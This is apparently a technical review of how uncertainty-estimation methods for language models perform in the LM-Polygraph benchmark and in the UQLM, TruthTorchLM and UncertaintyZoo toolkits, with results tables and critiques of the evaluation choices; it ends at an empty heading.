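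## What the LM-Polygraph benchmark found

In the journal version of their benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues found that no uncertainty method was best on every task. They compared 28 methods and variants on two open models and seven datasets. Three of the datasets have two correctness functions each, which gives 20 rankings across the two models. Eleven methods came first or tied for first in at least one ranking. DegMat did so most often, in seven.

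### The eleven tasks

Four of the datasets test question answering. CoQA has conversational sequences of short questions about a passage, TriviaQA has trivia questions with no supporting text, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8k has school mathematics problems with worked solutions of about 129 tokens. XSum pairs news articles with very short summaries, and two more datasets have sentences to translate into English, one from French and one from German. The benchmark uses up to 2,000 test items from each dataset. GSM8k has only 1,319, and the MMLU questions were limited to 100 from each of its 57 subjects.

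A separate test covers individual claims in biographies written in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Vashurin and colleagues mention "eleven tasks" without listing them, but seven datasets and four languages add up to eleven.

The benchmark tested two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, on all seven datasets. A base model is trained to continue text but has no further training in following instructions. The team could run both white-box and black-box methods on these two models. They treated the instruction-tuned versions of both models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, as black boxes and tested them only on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU.

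The benchmark measured correctness by accuracy on MMLU and GSM8k, and by AlignScore on CoQA and TriviaQA. AlignScore checked whether the model's answer supports the reference answer, so a reply that names the right city and adds an explanation can still get full credit. The team graded summaries with both ROUGE-L and AlignScore, and translations with both AlignScore and COMET, a model built to judge translations.

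All the results use PRR, but those by dataset are labeled "PRR 50%", which the article doesn't explain. The label probably means that the curve stops once half of the answers have been removed. Every answer in the more certain half would then count equally, whereas full PRR gives much more weight to the few most certain answers. Most scores have a margin of ±0.01, so a lead of 0.01 means little.

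### Question answering

In each cell of this table, the first PRR is for Stable LM and the second for Mistral.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 |
| CCP | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.53 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.48 |
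| SAR | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| DegMat | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.29 / 0.38 |
| P(True) | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.13 / −0.12 | −0.29 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.00 |

HUQ-MD merges a ranking by token probabilities with a ranking by Mahalanobis distance. Lexical similarity, computed here with ROUGE-L, measures how many words the sampled answers share.

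DegMat had the best score on CoQA and TriviaQA with both models, though on Mistral it tied with a variant of SAR on CoQA and with SAR on TriviaQA. It beat MSP by 0.07 to 0.09 on Stable LM but by only 0.02 to 0.04 on Mistral. DegMat requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing them with each other.

On MMLU the order reverses. MSP was best on Stable LM and CCP on Mistral, where MSP and three other methods followed at 0.47. Vashurin and colleagues attribute the sampling methods' poor results to the format, since a model choosing from a few options produces samples that can't vary much. Sampling also gives only a rough estimate of a probability that MSP computes directly. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all agree about 60 percent of the time. At 0.85, they will still all agree about 20 percent of the time. If two such questions each produce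 ten identical samples, DegMat gives them the same score, while MSP still ranks one above the other.

On GSM8k, HUQ-MD was the best method for Stable LM and CCP was the best for Mistral. DegMat, the best method on CoQA, trailed them by 0.23 and 0.19, respectively. On the other three question-answering datasets, HUQ-MD scored within 0.01 of perplexity, so adding the Mahalanobis distance made almost no difference. It helped on GSM8k, the only one of the four datasets where the distance was somewhat useful on its own.

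Averaged over the four datasets, MSP and CCP tie for first place on Stable LM at 0.43. On Mistral, they tie with SAR at 0.48. DegMat averages only 0.03 to 0.04 lower, but it did much better on two datasets and much worse on the other two.

Some methods' scores varied more between models than between datasets. On MMLU, mean token entropy, which averages how spread out the model's probabilities are at each step, scored 0.45 with Mistral and 0.08 with Stable LM. Rényi divergence, which measures how far each token's distribution is from a uniform one, scored 0.00 with Mistral and 0.41 with Stable LM. Researchers who tested only one of these models would have recommended one method for multiple-choice questions and dismissed the other.

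The ranking of methods on CoQA changed between versions of the same project. In *LM-Polygraph* (2023), MSP had a PRR of 0.44 with Llama 2 and the default DegMat had 0.12, with ROUGE-L as the correctness function. In the first preprint of the larger study by Vashurin and colleagues, MSP was still marginally ahead of every other method with Mistral, but DegMat led in the journal version. The models changed after 2023 and the grading changed between all three versions, so it is unclear from the papers how much each change contributed to the reversal.

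### Chat models as black boxes

With the instruction-tuned models, the black-box sampling methods again did best on CoQA and TriviaQA. For GPT-4o-mini, Eccentricity had a PRR of 0.36 on CoQA and 0.60 on TriviaQA. The best method that asked the model for its confidence had a PRR of 0.28 on CoQA and 0.55 on TriviaQA.

On MMLU, asking the model for its confidence clearly worked better than sampling for two of the three models. The best result for GPT-4o-mini was 0.44, from a two-step prompt that asks first for several guesses and then for a confidence in each. The best sampling method, EigV, scored 0.32. For Mistral, a prompt that has the model reason before it answers scored 0.34, and the best sampling method scored 0.27. For Stable LM, the best method of each kind scored 0.23.

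A prompt that asks for reasoning or for several guesses can change the answer as well as the confidence, which complicates these comparisons. The reasoning prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MMLU from 0.76 to 0.79 and lowered Stable LM's from 0.51 to 0.43. A method's PRR then measures how well it ranks a different set of answers, with a different number of errors.

P(True) was usually no better than chance on the base models. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that models of 7 and 12 billion parameters may be too small to identify gaps in their own knowledge, but results from the instruction-tuned versions cast some doubt on this. Those versions have the same number of parameters, yet a black-box form of P(True) did much better on them. Mistral's score rose from −0.12 to 0.35 on TriviaQA, and Stable LM's rose from −0.29 to 0.16 on MMLU. Instruction tuning may matter as much as size, although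 the black-box form also works differently, since it counts "True" replies instead of reading a probability. On CoQA, the black-box form failed with every model, including GPT-4o-mini, where it scored 0.01.

### Summaries and translations

Here the correctness function affects which method does best as much as the dataset does. The first number in each cell is again for Stable LM and the second for Mistral.

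| Method | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, AlignScore | French, COMET | French, AlignScore | German, COMET | German, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.24 / 0.06 | −0.09 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.00 / 0.07 | −0.41 / −0.33 | 0.37 / 0.42 | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Conditional PMI | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.28 | −0.18 / −0.12 | −0.03 / −0.05 | −0.20 / −0.11 | −0.05 / −0.03 |
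| Semantic entropy | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.15 |
| SAR | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.18 |
| DegMat | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.41 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
| Eccentricity | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.28 / 0.30 |

On summaries, most methods that read only token probabilities scored near or below zero. When summaries were graded with AlignScore, mean token entropy did much worse than discarding summaries at random. The sampling methods did better. Semantic entropy and DegMat tied for the highest score on Stable LM at 0.30, and a simple count of meaning groups scored highest on Mistral at 0.31.

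Conditional pointwise mutual information (conditional PMI), a token-probability method, is an exception. At tokens where the model was uncertain, it raises the uncertainty score if the model would have been likely to write the same token without seeing the article. Its PRR on Stable LM's summaries was 0.61 with ROUGE-L, more than twice that of any other method, but 0.04 with AlignScore on the same summaries. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy arises because ROUGE-L measures summary quality poorly.

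Stable LM's summaries averaged 0.03 on AlignScore and Mistral's averaged 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Either nearly all the summaries were bad, or AlignScore is too strict when it compares a summary with a single short reference. In both cases, the ranking of uncertainty methods depends on whether a method finds the few summaries graded well above zero, which is a narrower test than the word "summarisation" suggests.

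For translation, the best family of methods depends on the correctness function. With COMET, SAR was best on Stable LM's translations from French and tied with MSP on its translations from German, while mean token entropy was best on Mistral's translations from both languages. With AlignScore, DegMat was best on Stable LM's translations from both languages, and Eccentricity was best on Mistral's. On Stable LM's translations from French, SAR beat DegMat by 0.15 with COMET but trailed it by 0.12 with AlignScore, although the translations and uncertainty scores were the same in both cases.

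A likely reason is that AlignScore and the helper model behind DegMat and Eccentricity both measure whether one text supports another. Two translations that differ only in fluency may score equally well with both models but get different COMET scores. The same results could therefore lead a team concerned with mistranslated facts to choose a different method than a team concerned with overall translation quality.

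SAR had the best average rank across all six columns on both models, 4.75 on Stable LM and 4.42 on Mistral, although it came first in only two of the twelve rankings. Its average PRR was 0.26 on each model, practically the same as DegMat's 0.26 and 0.25.

### Output length

Vashurin and colleagues also pooled the answers of both base models from all seven datasets, sorted them by length into seven groups of about equal size, and computed PRR in each group with AlignScore as the correctness function.

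| Characters in the answer | MSP | CCP | Semantic entropy | SAR | DegMat | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.51 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
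| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

MSP and perplexity both fell from 0.71 on the shortest answers to 0.26 on the longest. MSP's drop fits the way it works, since the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token. But perplexity corrects for length, so this can't be the only cause. Long answers also leave more room for harmless variation in wording and content, which lowers token probabilities and so registers as uncertainty.

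DegMat scored 0.64 in the first group and 0.63 in the last, with higher scores of up to 0.78 in between. It scored higher than MSP in every group from seven characters up. P(True) had a negative score in all seven groups.

Vashurin and colleagues call SAR the most robust method across lengths. Its scores stayed between 0.52 and 0.73, but DegMat's range was almost as narrow, from 0.56 to 0.78, and DegMat scored higher than SAR in six of the seven groups. The strongest evidence for SAR's reliability is its average ranks in the results by dataset, where it led on both models for summaries and translations, and on Mistral for question answering.

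The pooled figures are also much higher than those for individual datasets. For outputs of 139 to 210 characters, DegMat's PRR is 0.78. On the datasets with long outputs (GSM8k, XSum and the translations), its highest PRR with accuracy or AlignScore is 0.34. The "50%" in the other tables may account for part of the gap, but pooling probably accounts for more. As in the calibration results, a method can score well on pooled data just by rating summaries as more doubtful than translations.

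Length and task are also hard to separate in this design because the shortest outputs are mostly MMLU's option letters and the longest are mostly mathematics solutions. The decline of MSP may be due to length, task type, or both. A cleaner test would vary only answer length, keeping the model and questions the same.

### Claims in biographies

For the claim test, GPT-4 listed the most famous people since 1900. Four smaller models then wrote biographies of 100 people, each up to 256 tokens. Mistral 7B v0.1 wrote in English, Jais 13B in English and Arabic, Vikhr 7B in Russian and Yi 6B in Chinese. GPT-4 split the biographies into single claims and matched each claim to the tokens that express it. The matching failed for about 5 percent of claims. GPT-4 then reasoned about each claim and labelled it supported, unsupported or unknown. The team dropped the unknown claims, which were at most 8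 percent of the total for any model and language.

The test includes only six methods, none of which compares samples. The table gives their AUROC, with unsupported claims counting as errors.

| | English, Mistral | English, Jais | Arabic, Jais | Russian, Vikhr | Chinese, Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,499 | 1,100 | 1,031 | 3,104 | 2,703 |
| Share unsupported | 20.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 58.6% | 20.0% |
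| MSP | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| CCP | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

CCP was best in the first four columns and tied with P(True) in Chinese, where the other methods were close to chance. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made Yi better at judging its own confidence. CCP's lead on the English biographies by Jais could be noise, since its score of 0.68 and MSP's 0.65 each have a margin of ±0.03.

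The team also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged claims that are unsupported as a system flags more claims. Random flagging scores about the same as the overall share of unsupported claims. CCP's highest score, 0.80, is for Russian, where random flagging would score about 0.59. Its 0.46 for Mistral's English claims is a larger gain over random flagging, which would score only 0.21. In Chinese, CCP's 0.25 is barely above the 0.20 expected by chance.

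CCP had an advantage in this test because the paper that introduced it also proposed the biography task. CCP ignores uncertainty about which fact to mention next, and a biography offers many possible next facts. The results support using CCP for that kind of text, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works on claims in, for example, a legal summary, where the source document limits what the model can mention.

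The figures also depend on the details of the procedure. In the first preprint, Vashurin and colleagues ran the test in English with the same two models, extracted 3,824 claims for Mistral, and labelled 9.5 percent of them unsupported. CCP's AUROC was 0.63 on Mistral and 0.74 on Jais in the preprint, compared with 0.74 on Mistral and 0.68 on Jais in the journal version. CCP ranked first both times, but it did better on Jais in the preprint and on Mistral in the journal version.

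To check GPT-4's labels, three people judged a subset of claims in each language.

| Language | Claims checked | GPT-4 agrees with people | Share false in the subset | Share unsupported in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 98% | 16.5% | 20.5% (Mistral) |
| Arabic | 132 | 89% | 28.3% | 17.4% |
| Russian | 275 | 89% | 15.6% | 58.6% |
| Chinese | 100 | 89% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

The human annotators agreed well with one another, and Vashurin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is reliable enough to serve as the ground truth. The evidence for this is good for English, though the sample is small, and weak for Russian. Only 15.6 percent of the 275 checked claims were false, whereas GPT-4 found 58.6 percent of the claims in the main test unsupported. If the checked claims were a random sample from the main test, GPT-4's measured error rate of 11 percent could hardly explain this gap.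 They must therefore differ in some way from the claims in the main test, so GPT-4's 89 percent accuracy on them may not apply there.

### The team's advice and how far it reaches

Vashurin and colleagues recommend token-probability methods for short answers, because these often match sampling methods with much less computation. For multiple-choice questions they name MSP, perplexity and CCP. For longer outputs they prefer sampling, with semantic entropy, DegMat or lexical similarity, and they single out SAR as effective for both short and long outputs. They recommend CCP for checking claims. They advise against asking a model how confident it is, except perhaps with large models such as GPT-4o-mini. They want every future comparison to include MSP, which many papers on new methods had left out in favour of weaker baselines.

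The advice about MSP has the strongest support. MSP needs no extra computation, and no other method had a higher average PRR on question answering with either base model. A new method that doesn't outperform MSP on short answers is therefore of little use for them.

The advice on short and long outputs rests on two base models that were small when the team chose them and are now old. They answered 57 and 64 percent of the MMLU questions correctly. The experiment can show how the methods rank when a model makes many mistakes, including on school mathematics, but a much stronger model makes fewer and perhaps different mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model in the study, but the team ran no white-box methods on it and gave it no mathematics, summarization or translation tasks. The study therefore didn't test whether CCP or SAR would beat DegMat on a model of that quality.

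The averages can also favor the worse method for a particular task. Across Stable LM's summaries and translations, perplexity has a higher average PRR than MSP (0.17 against 0.12), but MSP does better in all four translation columns. Perplexity's higher average comes entirely from the summaries, and mostly from ROUGE-L, a measure that Vashurin and colleagues distrust for summarization.

AlignScore measures correctness for five of the seven datasets, the comparison by length and the calibration results, so any systematic error in its grades affects most of the study. The effect could be large enough to change rankings, since replacing AlignScore with COMET would have moved DegMat from first or second place to behind SAR on all four translation panels.

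## Other toolkits and what their own tests show

LM-Polygraph suits researchers who run an open model on their own machines, because most of its methods need the model's probabilities or internal states. Three other open-source toolkits are designed differently, and each toolkit's developers have published their own test of it.

UQLM, from the American health-care company CVS Health, is for people who build applications on commercial chat models. In *UQLM*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) call LM-Polygraph valuable but see room for tools that non-specialists can use more easily. Their package reaches models through LangChain, a library that provides one interface to many providers, so it works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models as well as open models on a user's own computer. Every scorer returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and a higher number means the answer is more likely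 to be right. In LM-Polygraph, a higher score means the answer is less likely to be right, and the scores have no common scale.

TruthTorchLM, a library from the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One, is mainly for researchers. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 30 "truth methods", some of which are not uncertainty methods. GoogleSearchCheck looks for evidence online, MiniCheck compares an answer with a document, MultiLLMCollab uses several models, and LARS and SAPLMA learn from labelled answers. The library runs open models through Hugging Face, the main site for distributing them, and commercial models through LiteLLM, which plays the same role as LangChain.

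*UncertaintyZoo* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025), from Tianjin University, is aimed at software engineering tasks such as finding security flaws in code. It lists 29 methods, but 21 work only on classification, where the model picks from a fixed list of labels, so most of the collection can't be used for open-ended answers.

| | UQLM | TruthTorchLM | UncertaintyZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text only for black-box and judge scorers, token probabilities for the rest | Ranges from text only to internal states | Output probabilities for most methods, internal states for some |
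| Methods | About 24 for short answers, plus long-text and code scorers | More than 30 | 29 |
| Long text | Scores each claim and can delete doubtful ones | Scores each claim | No scoring by claim |
| Built-in evaluation | Graders, calibration measures and plots | AUROC, PRR, F1 and accuracy on built-in datasets | None described in its paper |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Not stated in its paper |
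| Latest release or paper | Version 0.6.8, November 2026 | Paper, 2025 | Paper, 2025 |

The count for UQLM comes from its download page, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, and its licence comes from *uqlm*, the package's index entry on Ecosyste.ms. The licence for TruthTorchLM comes from the *TruthTorchLM* package page (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025).

A smaller package, omniuq, offers three methods and lists its own result for each, in two cases next to the figure from the method's original paper.

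### One question through UQLM

Suppose a developer asks a model how many symphonies Jean Sibelius composed. The right answer is seven.

1. **Generate.** The model answers "Seven". If the provider returns token probabilities, UQLM keeps them. Assume that the answer is one token with probability 0.9.
2. **Sample.** UQLM sends the same question five more times, with some randomness, and gets "Seven", "Seven", "7", "Seven" and "Eight".
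3. **Compare.** Each scorer checks the samples in its own way. The scorers that compare meanings use a version of DeBERTa, as LM-Polygraph does. Assume that DeBERTa is certain each time, and correct in treating "7" and "Seven" as the same.
4. **Score.** Each scorer turns the comparison into a confidence.

| Scorer | What it finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Three of five samples have the same text as the answer | 0.60 |
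| Non-contradiction | Four of five samples do not contradict the answer | 0.80 |
| Semantic negentropy | Six answers form a group of five and a group of one | 0.75 |
| Minimum token probability | The least likely token has probability 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Self-judge | The same model, shown its answer in a fresh conversation, replies "Correct" | 1.00 |

Semantic negentropy is semantic entropy turned into a confidence. With $m$ samples and the original answer, there are $m+1$ answers to group, so the largest possible entropy is $\log(m+1)$. The score is

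$$\text{NSN} = 1 - \frac{\text{SE}}{\log(m+1)}$$

Here the entropy of a five-to-one split is 0.45 and the maximum is 1.79, which gives 0.75.

The developer can use any one of these numbers or combine them. By default, UQLM combines exact match, non-contradiction and the self-judge, following an earlier method called BSDetector.

5. **Tune (optional).** The developer supplies questions with known answers. The model answers them, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and an optimiser looks for the weights that give the best AUROC, or the best value of another chosen measure. If the weights came out as 0.1 for exact match, 0.4 for non-contradiction, 0.3 for token probability and 0.2 for the self-judge, the Sibelius answer would get 0.85.

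By default, the model that wrote the answers also grades them in the last step. CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026) explain that the developers replaced a specialised grading model in November 2025 because it had become hard to obtain. Self-grading is less circular than it sounds, because the model is given the correct answer and only has to compare its own answer with it.

UQLM's `use_best` setting can change the answer as well as the score. It can replace the original answer with one from the group of samples with the highest probability, so a user might receive "Seven" when the original answer was "Eight". Anyone who compares UQLM with another toolkit has to turn this setting off or grade the new answers separately.

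For long texts, UQLM breaks the original response into claims, samples more responses, and checks how many support each claim. It can then remove claims below a chosen confidence and rewrite the text from the rest. Some variants match each claim with its closest counterpart in every sample, and others generate a question for each claim and check whether new answers agree. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan, Bajaj and Skarbrevik, 2026), by the same developers, sorts such methods by how they split the text, score the pieces and combine the scores. For code, a language model judges whether two programs would always produce the same output, without running either.

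### UQLM's companion study

The developers' first large test, reported in the early preprint *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), covered six sets of 1,000 questions: two of arithmetic, two of multiple choice and two of short factual answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and drew 15 samples per question. They could calculate white-box scores only for Gemini, because their GPT-3.5 service returned no token probabilities.

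They measured F1, which combines the share of a scorer's accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that it accepts. The table lists the best scorer of each kind on Gemini's answers, with the tuned ensemble below.

| | CSQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K | AI2-ARC | PopQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best black-box scorer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Best white-box scorer | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
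| Best LLM judge | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Tuned ensemble | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The preprint concludes that the ensemble typically surpasses its individual components, and the abstract of the published version keeps that claim. The ensemble beat the best single scorer on F1 on one of six datasets, tied on two and lost on three. It ranked first or second by AUROC on four. The ensemble does protect against choosing a bad scorer. Minimum token probability did very well on NQ-Open and poorly on GSM8K, and a developer can't know beforehand which kind of dataset theirs resembles.

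F1 also overstates how well methods work on easy datasets. Gemini got 70 percent of the SVAMP arithmetic questions right, so a rule that accepts every answer would have an F1 of 0.82. The best scorer improves on that by only 0.07, and the LLM judge, at 0.60, is well below it. The judges had instructions to reply only with "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", so they could not work through the arithmetic. Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that the result could be quite different with newer models and a prompt that allows reasoning.

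Their other measure is the accuracy of the answers left after a threshold removes the doubtful ones. On NQ-Open, filtering with the best black-box scorer at a threshold of 0.6 raised accuracy from 28 to 63 percent. A developer would also need to know how many answers remain, since a strict threshold can raise accuracy by rejecting nearly everything.

### A second test of ensembles

In August 2026 the same group returned to the question with more data in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models on nine datasets: five of short questions, two of programming problems, and two that ask for long answers about rivers and edible mushrooms. They combined scores in four ways instead of one, adding logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees to the weighted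 average. They trained each combination on up to 70 percent of a dataset, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 25 random splits.

The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 30 of 32 settings. In the other two, the single scorer was ahead by 0.007 on a mathematics set with Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.002 on a factual set with GPT-4o-mini. The ensembles were also the best calibrated in 29 settings, and their expected calibration error never went above 0.06.

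Chauhan and colleagues point out that their comparison favours the single scorers, because they used the test data to pick the best one. But the ensembles had a similar advantage, because the count of 30 uses the best of the four combinations in each setting. The team recommends logistic regression as the default because it did well everywhere and often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. In their 2025 preprint, most single scorers had beaten logistic regression, so the team reversed its view when the models, scorers and datasets changed.

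The average gain is modest. This table averages AUROC over the 20 combinations of model and short-question dataset.

| Scorer or ensemble | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single scorer of any kind | 0.788 |
| Best ensemble of black-box scorers only | 0.787 |
| Best ensemble of all scorers | 0.819 |

Chauhan and colleagues describe black-box ensembles as nearly as effective as full ones because the black-box ensemble beat the best black-box scorer in 19 of 20 cases. That result doesn't compare the black-box ensemble with the full one. The black-box ensemble scores 0.03 lower than the full ensemble on average, which is about as much as the full ensemble gains over the best single scorer. The gap varies a lot. On the mathematics set OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the black-box ensemble scored 0.785 and the full ensemble scored 0.902.

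A few of the published figures are also inconsistent. On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best black-box scorer has an AUROC of 0.828, but the best scorer of any kind, black-box scorers included, has 0.818. That can't happen if both figures come from the same answers and splits, so something besides the choice of scorers must have differed. Other gaps of about 0.01 therefore deserve little weight.

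The team also tested whether an ensemble trained on one dataset works on a closely related one, such as another set of mathematics problems. The ensemble beat the best single scorer in 23 of 28 settings, and its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of an ensemble trained on the target dataset. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one company's model to another's, where an ensemble might do far worse.

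The grading is better supported than most. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the short answers, and two human annotators independently marked 400 of them. The annotators agreed with each other on 97.5 percent and with Gemini on 98.8 and 96.2 percent. Gemini agreed with the annotators equally often on its own answers and on GPT-4o's, so there is no sign of bias towards its own answers.

The main remaining argument against the ensembles is the extra work they require. Chauhan and colleagues argue that finding the best single scorer already takes labelled answers, and that the same labels can train an ensemble. But the full ensemble still needs more computation in use. It draws ten more answers to every question, compares them and asks for a judgement, whereas the best single scorer may be a token probability that the provider returns with the answer. Ensembles of scorers that need only one answer avoid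 the extra sampling, but they beat the best such scorer in only 11 of 20 cases.

### TruthTorchLM's benchmark

Yaldiz and colleagues compared 16 of their truth methods on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, 1,000 GSM8K problems and 50 requests for biographies. They used Llama 3 8B, an open model, and GPT-4o-mini, which can't be used with methods that need internal states. A language model graded the short answers. SAFE, an automated procedure, checked each claim in the biographies with Google searches. The table gives AUROC for a selection of the methods, with Llama 3 first and GPT-4o-mini second.

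| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS (trained on labels) | 0.861 / 0.852 | 0.834 / 0.840 | 0.677 / 0.640 |
| SAPLMA (trained on labels) | 0.850 / – | 0.815 / – | 0.651 / – |
| SAR | 0.804 / 0.835 | 0.768 / 0.764 | 0.674 / 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.699 / 0.735 | 0.682 / 0.681 |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 / 0.817 | 0.703 / 0.754 | 0.695 / 0.671 |
| P(True) | 0.727 / 0.772 | 0.654 / 0.833 | 0.670 / 0.658 |
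| Verbalized confidence | 0.759 / 0.836 | 0.579 / 0.652 | 0.698 / 0.717 |
| MultiLLMCollab | 0.632 / 0.778 | 0.689 / 0.933 | 0.681 / 0.671 |
| GoogleSearchCheck | 0.672 / 0.779 | – | – |

On short answers, the methods that learn from labels did best in three of the four columns. The exception is GPT-4o-mini's mathematics, where MultiLLMCollab scored 0.933, far above every other method. The same method scored only 0.689 on Llama's mathematics. On trivia, GoogleSearchCheck did worse than semantic entropy with both models, although it could look up the answer.

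The methods score much closer together on the biographies. With Llama, the 15 methods that have a score lie between 0.636 and 0.698, and LARS falls below semantic entropy. Asking the model for its confidence did best with both models. The test uses 1,764 claims for Llama and 1,290 for GPT-4o-mini, but each set comes from only 50 biographies, and claims about one person are likely to be right or wrong together. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on this task is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

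Yaldiz is first author of the paper that introduced LARS, and Bakman is first author of the paper that introduced MARS, another method in the library, so the team had a stake in how two of the methods scored. LARS scored highest on trivia and MARS ranked in the middle. LARS's lead is probably due more to its training labels than to any favouritism, since SAPLMA, which other researchers invented, scored nearly as well.

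Some of these figures also appear in Kang and colleagues' survey of hallucination detection, which reports the same AUROC and PRR, to three decimals, for Self-Detection and MARS on trivia with Llama 3. Kang also co-wrote the TruthTorchLM paper, and the two publications report the same experiment.

### UncertaintyZoo's test on insecure code

Wu and colleagues used the public Devign dataset to test how well their methods predict a model's errors in detecting vulnerable code. The models were CodeBERT, a small model they had trained on Devign to classify code as vulnerable or safe, and ChatGLM3, a general chat model with six billion parameters and no such training. They measured the Pearson correlation between a method's score and whether the model's prediction was correct. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

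For CodeBERT, a few methods based on token probabilities had correlations as strong as 0.953, while those of the ensemble methods were close to zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that token-probability methods are more effective than the others, at least for models trained on the task.

The best of these results probably come from scores that use the correct labels, so they aren't uncertainty scores in the usual sense. Wu and colleagues describe average negative log-likelihood, average probability and perplexity as measures of how well the model's probabilities fit the correct labels. With two labels, a prediction is right exactly when the correct label has a probability above 0.5, so a score computed from that probability already depends on whether the prediction is right. Nobody could compute such a score for new code whose status is unknown. The token impossibility score has a correlation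 of 0.953 and average probability has one of −0.953, so the two seem to use the same quantity.

The seven remaining token-probability methods have absolute correlations of 0.106 to 0.127. On a two-label task, all seven rank the predictions in the same order of uncertainty, so their AUROCs would be identical. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier label, the margin between the two labels is $2p - 1$, least confidence is $1 - p$, and the entropy and Gini scores also fall steadily as $p$ rises. The correlations differ slightly only because Pearson correlation depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

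Wu and colleagues say they code a correct prediction as 1, so a useful uncertainty score should correlate negatively with correctness, but least confidence has a correlation of +0.106 on CodeBERT. Either they actually used the reverse coding, or the model was right slightly more often when it was less sure.

On ChatGLM3 no correlation exceeds 0.295. Stable explanation confidence, the best method that doesn't appear to use the labels, has a correlation of 0.256 with a p-value of 0.30, roughly what one would expect from 20 predictions. Averaging over five runs may have distorted the p-value, but such a high value is hard to reconcile with a full test set. The evidence supports Wu and colleagues' second conclusion, that existing methods do poorly on generative models in this task, better than their first.

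### The same name for different calculations

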